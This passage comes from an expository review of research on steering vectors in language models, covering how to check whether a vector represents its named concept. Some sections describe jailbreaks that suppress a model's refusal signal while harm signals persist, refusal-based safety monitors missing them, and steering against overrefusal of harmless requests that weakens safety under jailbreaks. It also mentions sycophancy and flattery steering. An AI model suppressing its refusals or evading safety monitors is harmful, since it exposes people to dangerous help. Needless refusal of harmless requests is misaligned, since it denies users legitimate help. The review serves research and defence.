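The cosine would therefore be 0.95 if the masked words supplied only about 10% of the squared length. If 600 words contributed equally, masking 60 of them would have this effect. The masked words are the most distinctive ones, so they probably contribute more than an equal share, but 400 stories of about 300 words each contain thousands of different words. Masking also leaves in synonyms and any forms of the masked words that aren't on the list.

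The high cosines rule out a vector that depends on a few dozen words. The researchers would have to rerun the lexical baseline on the masked stories to rule out a vector that depends on vocabulary in general, but they report it only for the unmasked ones. If words alone still separated the masked stories with an AUROC of 0.95, most of the lexical signal would have survived the masking. Self-preservation is the most favourable of the ten cases because words alone did little better than guessing even before the masking.

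The drop to 0.78 for "utilitarian push" is also ambiguous. By the same formula, the masked words accounted for about 39% of that vector's squared length, but masking removes meaning along with vocabulary. If "push" becomes "thing" in a story about pushing someone off a bridge, the reader no longer knows what happened. A better test would be to rewrite the stories to describe the same events in other words.

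Scherbakov and colleagues also looked at which tokens carry the signal. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, a token's score on the vector correlated at 0.36 with how typical the current word was of the concept. By the output, this correlation had fallen to 0.075. At layer 22, the score depended more on the preceding words, with a correlation of 0.44, and punctuation marks gave a clearer signal than content words. So in the middle layers the vector doesn't simply detect the current word, but it could still reflect a running tally of typical words, which is what the 0.44 correlation measures.

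The passages that activate a vector most don't always express its concept, which matters to anyone who judges the vector by them. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that most of the highest-scoring passages for "desperate" and "surprised" contained no relevant emotion. Across the emotion vectors, 51.5% of the peaks fell on structural tokens that express no concept of their own, compared with 66.0% for 200 random directions. A peak on a comma isn't necessarily an error, because the activation there can summarise the preceding sentence, but a peak in a passage with no emotion is harder to explain. In chats and web text, a language model found a clear expression of the concept in only about half of the passages that scored highest on Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors.

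### Stories in another language

Translation replaces nearly all the words at once, so it masks the wording more thoroughly. Scherbakov and colleagues built each vector from stories in four of their five languages and tested it on stories in the fifth. The median AUROC was 0.997 to 0.999, which no vector tied to the spelling of English words could achieve. Some vectors also raised the scores of words in languages that the stories didn't use. For example, the vector for cooperation raised the scores of the Korean word for "together" and the Japanese word for "mutually".

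Translation can test whether a vector depends on particular words, but researchers need other evidence to rule out a related concept. A multilingual model may compute similar activations for "sorry" and its Mandarin equivalent, so a vector that tracks apologies could work in both languages without representing admitting error.

The language of the stories also affects the vectors, even after subtraction and even though both stories in a pair are in the same language. When the researchers computed the difference for each pair of stories separately, they could tell the Mandarin differences from the others with a median AUROC of 0.942 in Qwen3-8B, 0.979 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.990 in Gemma 2 9B. The contrast itself therefore differs slightly in Mandarin. In Qwen3-8B, the average Mandarin difference deviated from the average for the other languages by 9 to 12% of the vector's length. These deviations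 were partly similar across concepts, with one shared direction explaining 18 to 25% of their variation.

An offset of this size has little effect on classification. But someone who builds a vector from English stories alone cannot tell how much of it is specific to English.

The words that a vector favours are also a poor guide to whether two models share a concept. For the same concept, two models' lists of the 20 most favoured words had an average overlap of 0.028, where 1 would mean identical lists. Yet the three models largely agreed on which concepts resemble which. A typical concept's similarities to the other 1,035 had a rank correlation of 0.987 between models.

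### Reassigning the answer letters

Many vectors come from multiple-choice questions, where the wording that identifies an answer can be a single letter. An answer encoding is the way the possible answers are presented, including which letter stands for which answer. If a researcher builds and tests a vector with the same encoding, she can't tell whether it promotes an answer's meaning or its letter.

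Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated the two with questions about social norms from a dataset called NormBank. For instance, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. Each prompt described a situation, listed the options A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected, and ended with "Answer:". They recorded the activation at that point and subtracted the average for taboo situations from the average for expected ones. The resulting direction runs from taboo to expected, but also from A to C, because the model has read the options and is about to produce a letter.

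They then kept the direction fixed and reassigned the letters, for example to A = expected, B = taboo and C = normal. Steering that follows the meaning should now favour A, while steering that follows the letter should still favour C. Let Δ(A) be the change that steering makes to the log-probability of answering A, and likewise for B and C. Under this reassignment the two measures are

effect on the original letters = Δ(C) − Δ(A)
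effect on the intended meaning = Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Gao and colleagues call these the extraction-index effect and the semantic-label effect. They adjusted each one by subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length, then averaged the results over four models and three directions: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected.

| Meanings of A / B / C | Effect on original letters | Effect on intended meaning |
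|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

An effect of 3.00 multiplies the odds of one letter against the other by about 20. In the second row, steering raised the odds of the original letters by this factor but slightly lowered the odds of the intended meaning.

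A negative number in the last column doesn't mean that the direction carries no meaning, because the two measures share letters. Suppose that steering pushes the original letters apart by L and the intended meanings apart by M, and doesn't move the third option. In the second and third rows, where every letter changes its meaning, each push then counts half against the other:

effect on the original letters = L − M/2
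effect on the intended meaning = M − L/2

Solving these for the average of the two rows gives L ≈ 3.6 and M ≈ 1.2. In the last three rows, where only two letters are swapped, the interference cancels across the three directions, so the averages estimate L and M directly, at 3.6 and 0.9. With the original encoding the two pushes add, so the predicted total is 4.5 to 4.8, and the observed value is 4.63. By these estimates, about a fifth to a quarter of the original gain came from the meaning and the rest from the letters.

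The results differed between models, which the average doesn't show. In a larger test, the researchers also varied the order of the options and replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, making 108 conditions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect followed the meaning more than the original letters (2.20 against 1.55), while in Mistral 7B it followed the letters much more than the meaning (2.02 against 0.35). In every model, the letter mattered more than the line it was on. The effect also shrank when the letters were replaced. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 for the corresponding labels in X/Y/Z and 0.32 for those in 1/2/3, so the direction mostly promoted the literal letter and only weakly promoted "the third option".

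The letters still had the larger effect when Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model had answered correctly under all six assignments. This restriction matters because the models averaged only 47 to 51% correct without steering, where guessing gives 33%, and a model that can't tell taboo from expected can't supply a direction between them.

### The part of the direction that moves the letters

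To find out which part of the steering direction was responsible, Gao and colleagues computed the change to the activation that most steeply raised one letter's score relative to another's. They did this for many prompts and kept the 4 to 16 directions, depending on the model, that captured at least 90% of these changes on average. They then split the steering direction into the part within the space spanned by these directions and the part at right angles to it.

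The part within the set had only 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect on the original letters, while the other part kept 1.0%. This is partly because the method selects directions for their effect on letters. But a random vector of the same length within the set had less than a twentieth of the effect, so the steering direction was unusually well aligned with the letters.

Removing the letter component did not leave a direction that worked for the meaning. The remaining part had an effect of 0.006 on the intended meaning, measured in probability, compared with 0.018 for the whole direction. Recording the activation before the model had read the question and options gave a similar result. The effect on the letters fell by 98.3%, but the effect on the meaning also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007.

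A better remedy was to average six directions, one built under each letter assignment, so that the letters largely cancel. After rescaling to the original length, the averaged direction had a gain of 1.26 under the original encoding, down from 4.62 and close to the estimate of M above. The gain rose from 2.85 to 3.91 when the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected" instead of letters. Across the 108 conditions, Llama and Gemma now followed the meaning more than the letters, as Qwen already had, while Mistral still followed the letters slightly more.

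On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges actions as bad, ok or good, steering affected the intended meaning more than the letters under all five reassignments (0.156 against 0.030 in one of them). The choice of layer, rather than the dataset, may explain this. Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at middle layers for this test, but about three-quarters of the way through the network for NormBank. When they steered halfway through on NormBank, the effect on meaning was larger there too. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they steered at the later layers, and the effect on the letters was larger on average under all five reassignments, with Qwen again the exception.

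Researchers can also remove the answer options and let the model write freely. Gao and colleagues did this with published steering vectors for two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector strongly shifted the models' choices towards the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector did not increase sycophancy in multiple choice but raised it by 1.11 points on a ten-point scale in free text. A test with lettered options can therefore miss an effect on free text, or suggest one that isn't there.

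### The word "red" and red ink

The fourth check needs inputs that separate a concept from its vocabulary, and psychologists have used such inputs since the 1930s. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in a different colour, such as "RED" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. The word slows them down and causes mistakes.

In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into vectors in the same space and matches them by cosine similarity. They showed it images of ten colour words in each of ten inks. On the 90 images where word and ink conflicted, CLIP chose the right caption for the word 97.8% of the time and for the ink 20.0% of the time. When they compared each image with the bare names of its two colours, the image's vector was closer to that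 of the written colour name in 87 of the 90 cases. So a label such as "red" mostly picked out the written word, though someone asking for CLIP's concept of red would probably mean the colour.

The researchers then built separate vectors for words and inks. To get the vector for red ink, they averaged the vectors of images with red ink, whatever the word, and kept the dimensions that varied least among them. They made the word vectors the same way. To turn red into blue, they subtracted the red vector from an image's vector and added the blue one. They counted this as a success if the result was closer to the caption for blue than to the one for red.

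| | Word | Ink |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of the vectors | 6.36 | 2.99 |
| Successful edits | 100% | 36.67% |
| Mean shift in similarity towards the target | +0.0934 | −0.0017 |

The ink vectors were also very similar to one another (average cosine similarity of about 0.79), so replacing one with another changed little. Editing word and ink together succeeded every time, but almost entirely because of the word edit.

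Some details of the method are unclear. The main text describes averages over all images with a given ink, while the appendix mentions only images where word and ink agree. If only those images were used, every image with red ink would also have the word "RED", and the two vectors would be identical. They differ, so the main text is probably right. The appendix also describes scaling image vectors to length 1. The difference between two averages of such vectors can't be longer than 2, so the lengths in the table must come from unscaled vectors. Their ratio, about two to one, is more informative than their size. The success rate for ink is hard to interpret without the same measurement on unedited images, because CLIP often ranked the wrong ink first before any edit.

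In one control, the researchers replaced the colour words with nonsense such as "GRIV". About 78% of CLIP's answers then matched the ink colour, so the image vectors do contain information about colour. In a second control, they printed "zarp" and added it to the list of possible colours, and CLIP chose "zarp" every time. CLIP's answers therefore follow the written text when it matches one of the captions, even if the text has no meaning.

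The ink vectors may also be weak only in CLIP, or only when built this way, and Teker and colleagues acknowledge that colour may be spread more widely than their averages capture. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, built colour vectors from images of plain coloured shapes in three newer models that can describe pictures. Replacing the red vector with the blue one made one of these models describe a red rose as blue. Vectors for a visible colour, built without its name, can therefore change the colour a model reports. The images contained no conflicting words, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would follow the word or the visible colour.

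### Changing only the dose

A concept is harder to separate from its vocabulary with text alone, but changing a number in the text can do it. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues used a cheerful message from someone who has taken Tylenol, feels great and wants help getting more. They changed only the dose, from a harmless 1,000 mg to a dangerous 9,000 mg overdose. A vector that follows emotional vocabulary should activate equally at both doses. They found that an emotion vector's activation changed with the dose, before the model had begun its reply.

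Scherbakov and colleagues repeated the test on three models with their own vectors, and added cough syrup and ibuprofen. As a control, they used a nearly identical message about walking 1,000 to 9,000 steps, in case the vectors were responding to larger numbers. They measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the activation on the last token of the prompt. For the vectors they displayed, similarity rose with the dose of all three drugs and stayed nearly flat for steps. Similarity to a random direction also stayed nearly flat.

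But for each model they showed only the top two of 1,036 vectors, ranked by the average rise across the three drugs minus the rise for steps. Among 1,036 independent random values, the largest is typically more than three standard deviations above the mean, so some vector would look impressive even if none tracked danger. The concept vectors overlap a great deal, which reduces the number of independent chances but doesn't remove the problem. The ranking also favours vectors that respond little to steps, so the flat lines in the control are partly a result of the selection. A single random direction is also a weak comparison for the best two of 1,036 vectors.

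A fairer version would choose the vector in advance by its name, such as "fear", or choose it on Tylenol and test it on the other two drugs. It could also compare the selected vectors with the best two of 1,036 random directions. The original Tylenol result doesn't depend on this selection, so the replication's weakness is no reason to reject that result.

Even a clean result would not show which concept the vector represents. An overdose of any of the three drugs is frightening, but it is also a medical problem and a reason for the model to prepare a warning. Changing the number of hours since a hiker was last seen would help to distinguish these possibilities, because activation along a fear vector should rise with the hours, while activation along a drug-overdose vector should not.

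## Checking what changes when the model is steered

The simplest way to check a steering vector is to steer a model with it and see whether the model does what the vector's name suggests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that steering chat models by adding a "refusal direction" made them refuse harmless requests, such as one for three health benefits of yoga. The replies would look much the same whether the direction represented refusal, made the models treat yoga as dangerous, or raised the probability of the words "I'm sorry".

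To tell such explanations apart, a researcher can have the steered model write freely as well as choose between fixed answers. They can also measure how related behaviours change and look for cases where two candidate concepts would lead to opposite answers.

Testing with free text matters because some vectors work in only one format. Gao and colleagues tested published refusal and sycophancy vectors and got different results for lettered options and free text. But free text is harder to score. The 2024 refusal study counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method would wrongly count a reply that apologised and then helped, and would miss one that declined in other words. The researchers therefore used a second model to check replies for harmful content. That check helps with dangerous requests, but it can't distinguish a refusal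 from a proper answer to the yoga question because both are harmless.

### Harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' common assumption that the refusal direction also represents the model's judgement that a request is harmful. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed markers that the chat format adds to end the user's turn. The model has read the full instruction at both tokens.

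Harm and refusal usually go together, so the researchers also collected harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They then checked which of the two usual groups, refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones, had the more similar activations:

| Request | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
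| harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

The activations tended to group by whether the request was harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model refused it at the end of the prompt. To get a harmfulness direction, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction separates refused from accepted requests at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

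Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so a researcher who measured only refusals could have given both the same name. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a model that treated a request as harmful should give an agreeable answer instead of a refusal. Steering with the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly" for harmless requests, such as one about making a cake. With the refusal direction, the answer generally stayed "No".

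The unchanged "No" is weak evidence by itself. If the refusal direction promotes words of refusal, it probably promotes "No" as well, which could hide a change in the model's judgement. Harmful requests make a better test because the right answer is "Certainly". In an example from their conference slides, Zhao and colleagues added the refusal direction to a question about a bomb-making request, and the answer became "No". If the direction had made the model judge the request as more harmful, "Certainly" should have become more likely. It would also be hard to explain why the harmfulness direction leads to refusals when the extra question is missing if it merely promoted the word "Certainly".

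So "refusal" does not name the model's judgement of harm, and it may not quite name refusing either. A reader commenting on a blog post about the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a model that refused would decline to answer it. The author replied that "refusal" is a functional name for a direction that elicits words of refusal. The author expected that, if the model were not given two prescribed answers, it would produce a mixture of real refusals and replies similar to "No".

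The name "harmfulness" also needs some caution. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. It may also depend on how requests end. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the instruction's last token explained the scores along a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. A researcher who builds such a direction should therefore give the harmful and harmless requests the same endings.

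Later work supports the separation itself. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families, although the similarity between the two directions varies from layer to layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Some evidence also suggests that the harmfulness direction forms before the model is trained to refuse. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report, finds that directions taken from late in pretraining modestly affect the finished chat model in the expected way.

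The distinction matters in practice for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. A safety monitor that used the refusal direction to detect harm would miss these attacks. On Qwen2, a monitor based on harmfulness correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harm.

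### Side effects on related behaviour

A vector can have the intended effect and still be too broad for its name. Steering is specific if it changes only what it should, and Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide this specificity into three parts. General specificity means that steering leaves fluency and unrelated abilities intact. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same, and robust specificity means that this behaviour stays the same even on unusual or adversarial prompts. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they surveyed, eight had checked fluency or general performance, two had checked related behaviour, and none had checked related behaviour under adversarial prompts.

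Their own example is overrefusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one about making a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five steering methods to reduce it in four models, and included examples meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the results for difference-in-means. The safety score measures how rarely a second model judged the replies harmful.

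| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on the same requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

On plain requests, the vector seemed to reduce overrefusal with little downside. With jailbreaks, safety fell by 5 to 30 percentage points for every combination of method and model, a drop that would not have shown up in tests of plain requests alone. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although one method badly damaged Qwen's fluency and its scores on knowledge and mathematics.

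The vectors may weaken refusal in general. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above 0. A plain request for a bomb scores 5, the prop knife request scores 1, and the bomb request with a jailbreak also scores 1 because the jailbreak suppresses the refusal signal. If steering subtracts 2 from every score, the model still refuses the plain bomb request but answers the other two. "Less refusal" would then be a more accurate name for the vector than "less overrefusal", but we couldn't tell the difference by testing only plain requests.

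One of the five methods removes from the overrefusal direction the component along a direction for refusing harmful requests, which makes the two perpendicular. Safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points. Perpendicular vectors can affect the same behaviour because later layers combine them, so the researcher has to measure the behaviour itself.

### Whether related values move together

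Side effects can also be evidence for a name if a theory predicts them. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges values in a circle. People who hold one value tend to hold its neighbours too, as with achievement and power, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. If a vector represents achievement as the theory describes it, steering with it should also make the model favour power and disfavour values on the opposite side.

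Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested this with 20 values and 26,428 samples. Each sample has a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is neutral about it. Most came from a collection of real arguments, with neutral answers written by a language model. The researchers used 200 samples per value and subtracted the average of all 20 value vectors from each one, which removes what the vectors share. They then compared the cosine similarity of every pair with the theory's prediction:

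predicted similarity = cos(18° × k)

Here k is the number of steps around the circle between two values. Neighbours should have a similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart should have a similarity of 0, and opposite values should have a similarity of −1.

They tested seven steering methods. Four use differences between activations, and three optimise a vector until the model prefers the desired answers. The table gives results for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The gain is how much more often the model chose the value's answer over the neutral one, and the last column is the rank correlation between measured and predicted similarities.

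| Method | Source of the vector | Gain (percentage points) | Correlation with theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS (uses sparse autoencoder features) | activation differences | 10.0 | 0.51 |
| Contrastive activation addition | activation differences | 11.7 | 0.46 |
| SphericalSteer | activation differences | 9.4 | 0.40 |
| ODESteer | activation differences | 9.7 | 0.27 |
| BiPO | optimised for behaviour | 8.9 | 0.12 |
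| OPT | optimised for behaviour | 9.6 | 0.11 |
| COLD-Steer | optimised for behaviour | 5.5 | 0.03 |

OPT and SphericalSteer gave nearly the same gain, but only SphericalSteer's vectors clearly followed the circle. This difference could be harmless, since vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect. To check, Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value and measured the effect on the 19 others, adjusting for some vectors being stronger overall and some values being easier to shift. When the vectors came from activation differences, related values moved together and opposing values moved apart. With optimised vectors, this pattern was almost absent.

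They conclude that optimised vectors may produce the right answers through shortcuts, without representing the value. The evidence from Qwen fits this better than the evidence from Llama 3.1 8B, the other model compared. On Llama, three of the four activation-difference methods gained 18 to 20 points and the optimised ones only 6 to 8, so the optimised vectors may have affected related values less partly because they steered the model more weakly. Across both models, agreement with the circle predicted the effects on other values only somewhat better than the gain did.

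SAS had the best correlation, and its ordinary linear correlation was also 0.51, so the predicted similarities account for only about a quarter of the variance in the measured ones. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹³, match a calculation that treats all 190 pairs of values as independent, but they aren't independent because each value belongs to 19 pairs. A fairer test would randomly reassign the 20 values to places on the circle and recompute the correlation.

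Some of the agreement may also come from the texts. A single argument can express several values, so the examples for neighbouring values may overlap. When the researchers favoured arguments that express only one value, the correlations fell but the gap between the two kinds of method remained. The gap also remained after they paraphrased every question and answer. But paraphrasing keeps the topic, and arguments about equality and tolerance often concern similar political questions.

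The gains are harder to interpret. In most samples a person wrote the answer that expresses the value and a model wrote the neutral one, so a vector that favoured human-sounding prose would score well on every value. Subtracting the average vector removes much of this effect from the comparison with the circle, but not from the gains. The gains also come from a choice between two answers, so they do not show whether the model would express the value in its own writing.

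Instruction tuning weakened the pattern. In the chat version of the same Qwen model, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.24 for contrastive activation addition. The strongest result therefore comes from a model that few people will use, since people mostly use chat versions.

This test can conflict with Goyal and Daumé's. A vector for achievement that leaves power unchanged fits Schwartz's theory poorly but is more specific. A developer who wants to adjust one behaviour should prefer few side effects. But a researcher who claims to have found the model's concept of achievement needs to show the side effects that the concept predicts, and so has to decide before the experiment which related behaviours should change.

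### Asking the model about an injected concept

Lindsey built vectors from single words for an experiment called concept injection. He told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so in some trials. He then added one of the vectors and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought, named the right concept, noticed the injection before mentioning the word, and replied coherently.

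Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported a thought. The vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement does not explain the result. In some failed trials, the vector still affected the answer. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

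*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* separates two rates that this measure combines. The detection rate is the share of injections that the model reports at all, and the introspection rate is the share that it both reports and names correctly. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured similar rates for 821 concepts in two larger open models, leaving out incoherent replies:

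| Model | Concepts | Reported an injection | Reported and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, at low strength | 500 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each rate | 821 | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 821 | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models detected injections much more often than they named the injected concept. Their wrong answers had little to do with that concept. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or later layers. They infer that the model detects that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that continued steering during the answer makes the right word more likely.

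Detection also depends on things unrelated to a vector's name. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* divided 500 concepts into 242 that Gemma detected often and 258 that it detected rarely. Detection averaged 66.1% for the first group. It fell to 39.0% when the researchers replaced only each vector's component along the single direction that separates the groups, using values from the rarely detected concepts. The model's willingness to report also matters. Suppressing its refusal behaviour raised detection at low strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3%.

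The models may be detecting something more general than an injection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, but they often classified the obsession prompts as injections too. Singh and colleagues then offered three answers: a manipulated prompt, an injected thought, or neither. Llama performed near chance and favoured "injected thought", while Qwen mostly chose "neither". The reports could therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything odd. Singh and colleagues conclude that this kind of experiment cannot establish introspection, not that the models lack it.

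Neither result undermines the vectors themselves. If a model says "bread" when researchers inject the "bread" vector and "silver" when they inject the "silver" vector, the vectors must carry something specific to each word. But this is a modest finding, because the researchers built each vector from a prompt that contained the word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls it unsurprising that a model can output "bread" after someone adds a "bread" direction in a late layer.

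Two of Lindsey's results go somewhat further. In one, he injected a vector built from text in capital letters, and the model associated the injected thought with loudness or shouting. This answer describes a property of the text, so it is harder to explain as a repetition of the vector's label, though Lindsey chose this example for display. In the other, he put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. The model called the word an accident when asked about it afterwards. When he injected the "bread" vector before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The vector therefore affected how the model explained an earlier word, not just which word came next.

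Neither experiment tests whether the "bread" state is active when the model processes a story about a bakery that never mentions bread. The experiments leave more untested for abstract concepts, which Opus 4.1 recognised best. If a model names "secrecy" after an injection, that shows the vector makes it talk about secrecy. A researcher could test whether the vector represents secrecy in the model's own behaviour by giving the model confidential information, injecting the vector and checking whether the model becomes less likely to share the information.

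### Vectors that work without readable words

Researchers can't reliably check a vector by using the logit lens to list the words it promotes, because a vector can work well even when the list makes no sense. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found this for function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as turning a word into its plural. Nadaf made each one by subtracting the average activation after 15 incorrect examples of the task from the average after 15 correct ones.

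The study covered 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight prompt templates, so "The past tense of walk is" might become "past_tense(walk) =". The study built a vector with each template and tested it with the other seven, which gave 56 combinations per task and model, or 4,032 in all. Most vectors still worked with the other templates. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy for plurals was 85% with the original template and 89% with the others. For translation into Spanish, it fell from 83% to 66%.

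Some vectors with over 90% accuracy had top tokens such as "deo" and "aber", which have no apparent connection to the task. This makes sense for a vector that represents an operation, because the right plural depends on the word in the prompt, and a vector that promoted "dogs" would not help with "cat".

Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the model's activations without steering, to see whether the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any layer. The table counts a task as steerable or readable if accuracy exceeded 10%:

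| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 58 | 3 |
| Not readable | 10 | 1 |

Both methods worked in most of the 72 combinations of task and model, but in some of the others their results differed greatly. For naming a country's capital, steering the base Llama model reached 88% accuracy, while the lens found the right answer in at most 5.6% of cases. Nadaf states that steering did at least as well as the lens for every task and model, but the three combinations in the upper right corner contradict this.

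The information may be present even when the logit lens fails to find it. The function vectors worked best in early layers, where activations may not yet have a form that the model's final step can turn into words. A lens trained separately for each layer might recover some of the answers. Nadaf didn't use one because it might learn the task itself, making it unclear whether an answer came from the model or the lens.

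## Teaching the model a new word and asking what it means

Nadaf found vectors that worked well even though the words they promoted made no sense. A researcher can ask the model what such a vector means, but models often answer incoherently while being steered. In neologism learning, the researcher avoids this problem by teaching the model a new word for the behaviour, then asking it to define the word with steering turned off.

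### Training one embedding

A neologism is a newly coined word. In this method it is a new token, and training changes only that token's embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. For flattery, the procedure went like this:

1. Add a token, written here as ~flattery, to the vocabulary. Give it the embedding of an unrelated word, in this case "single".
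2. Freeze every other parameter in the model.
3. Have a stronger model answer 700 questions three times each, flattering the user as much as possible. Pair each flattering answer with an ordinary one.
4. Add "Give me a ~flattery answer" to each question, and adjust the new embedding until the model favours the flattering answers.
5. Ask the model for synonyms of ~flattery, or for a description of ~flattery answers.

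The model receives the new token as one embedding, without the letters of "flattery", so it can't copy its definition from the researchers' label. When a prompt doesn't include the token, the model behaves exactly as it did before the token was added.

The fourth step needs a quantity to minimise. Let g(y) be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer y, and let y⁺ be the flattering answer and y⁻ the ordinary one. The quantity is

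−log σ(β[g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)]) − log σ(βg(y⁺))

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term rewards a preference for the flattering answer. Training could achieve that by making both answers less likely, as long as the ordinary one fell further, so the second term also rewards raising the probability of the flattering answer itself.

Hewitt and colleagues then measured how much of the difference between ordinary and training answers the token reproduced:

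share of gap closed = (score with token − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for a "single-sentence" token averaged 1.2. On 100 new questions, the token closed 98% of this gap. The average for seven simple concepts was 92%.

A plain instruction can work as well as a trained token when the concept has a good English name. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two tokens in Mistral 7B. For answers under 50 words, the token closed 95.5% of the gap and an English instruction closed 94.8%. For child-friendly answers, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% compared with the token's 69.2%.

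New words are more useful when a concept has no name. Hewitt and colleagues trained one token on answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigned a higher probability than it did to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 66.7% of the time with the token and 28.1% with five examples in the prompt instead. For short answers, the five examples worked better than a token.

### The argument for new words

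Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) introduced the method in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* to illustrate a broader argument. They start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Some machine concepts have no human counterpart. In earlier work that they cite, researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues expect careful inspection to reveal differences even in concepts that seem shared.

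Familiar names can hide those differences. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found that a single unit in a network tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and the unit became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that a new word for the machine's version would remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't discovered yet. People could also combine a new word with ordinary language, for example by asking for an answer that is good in the model's sense but short.

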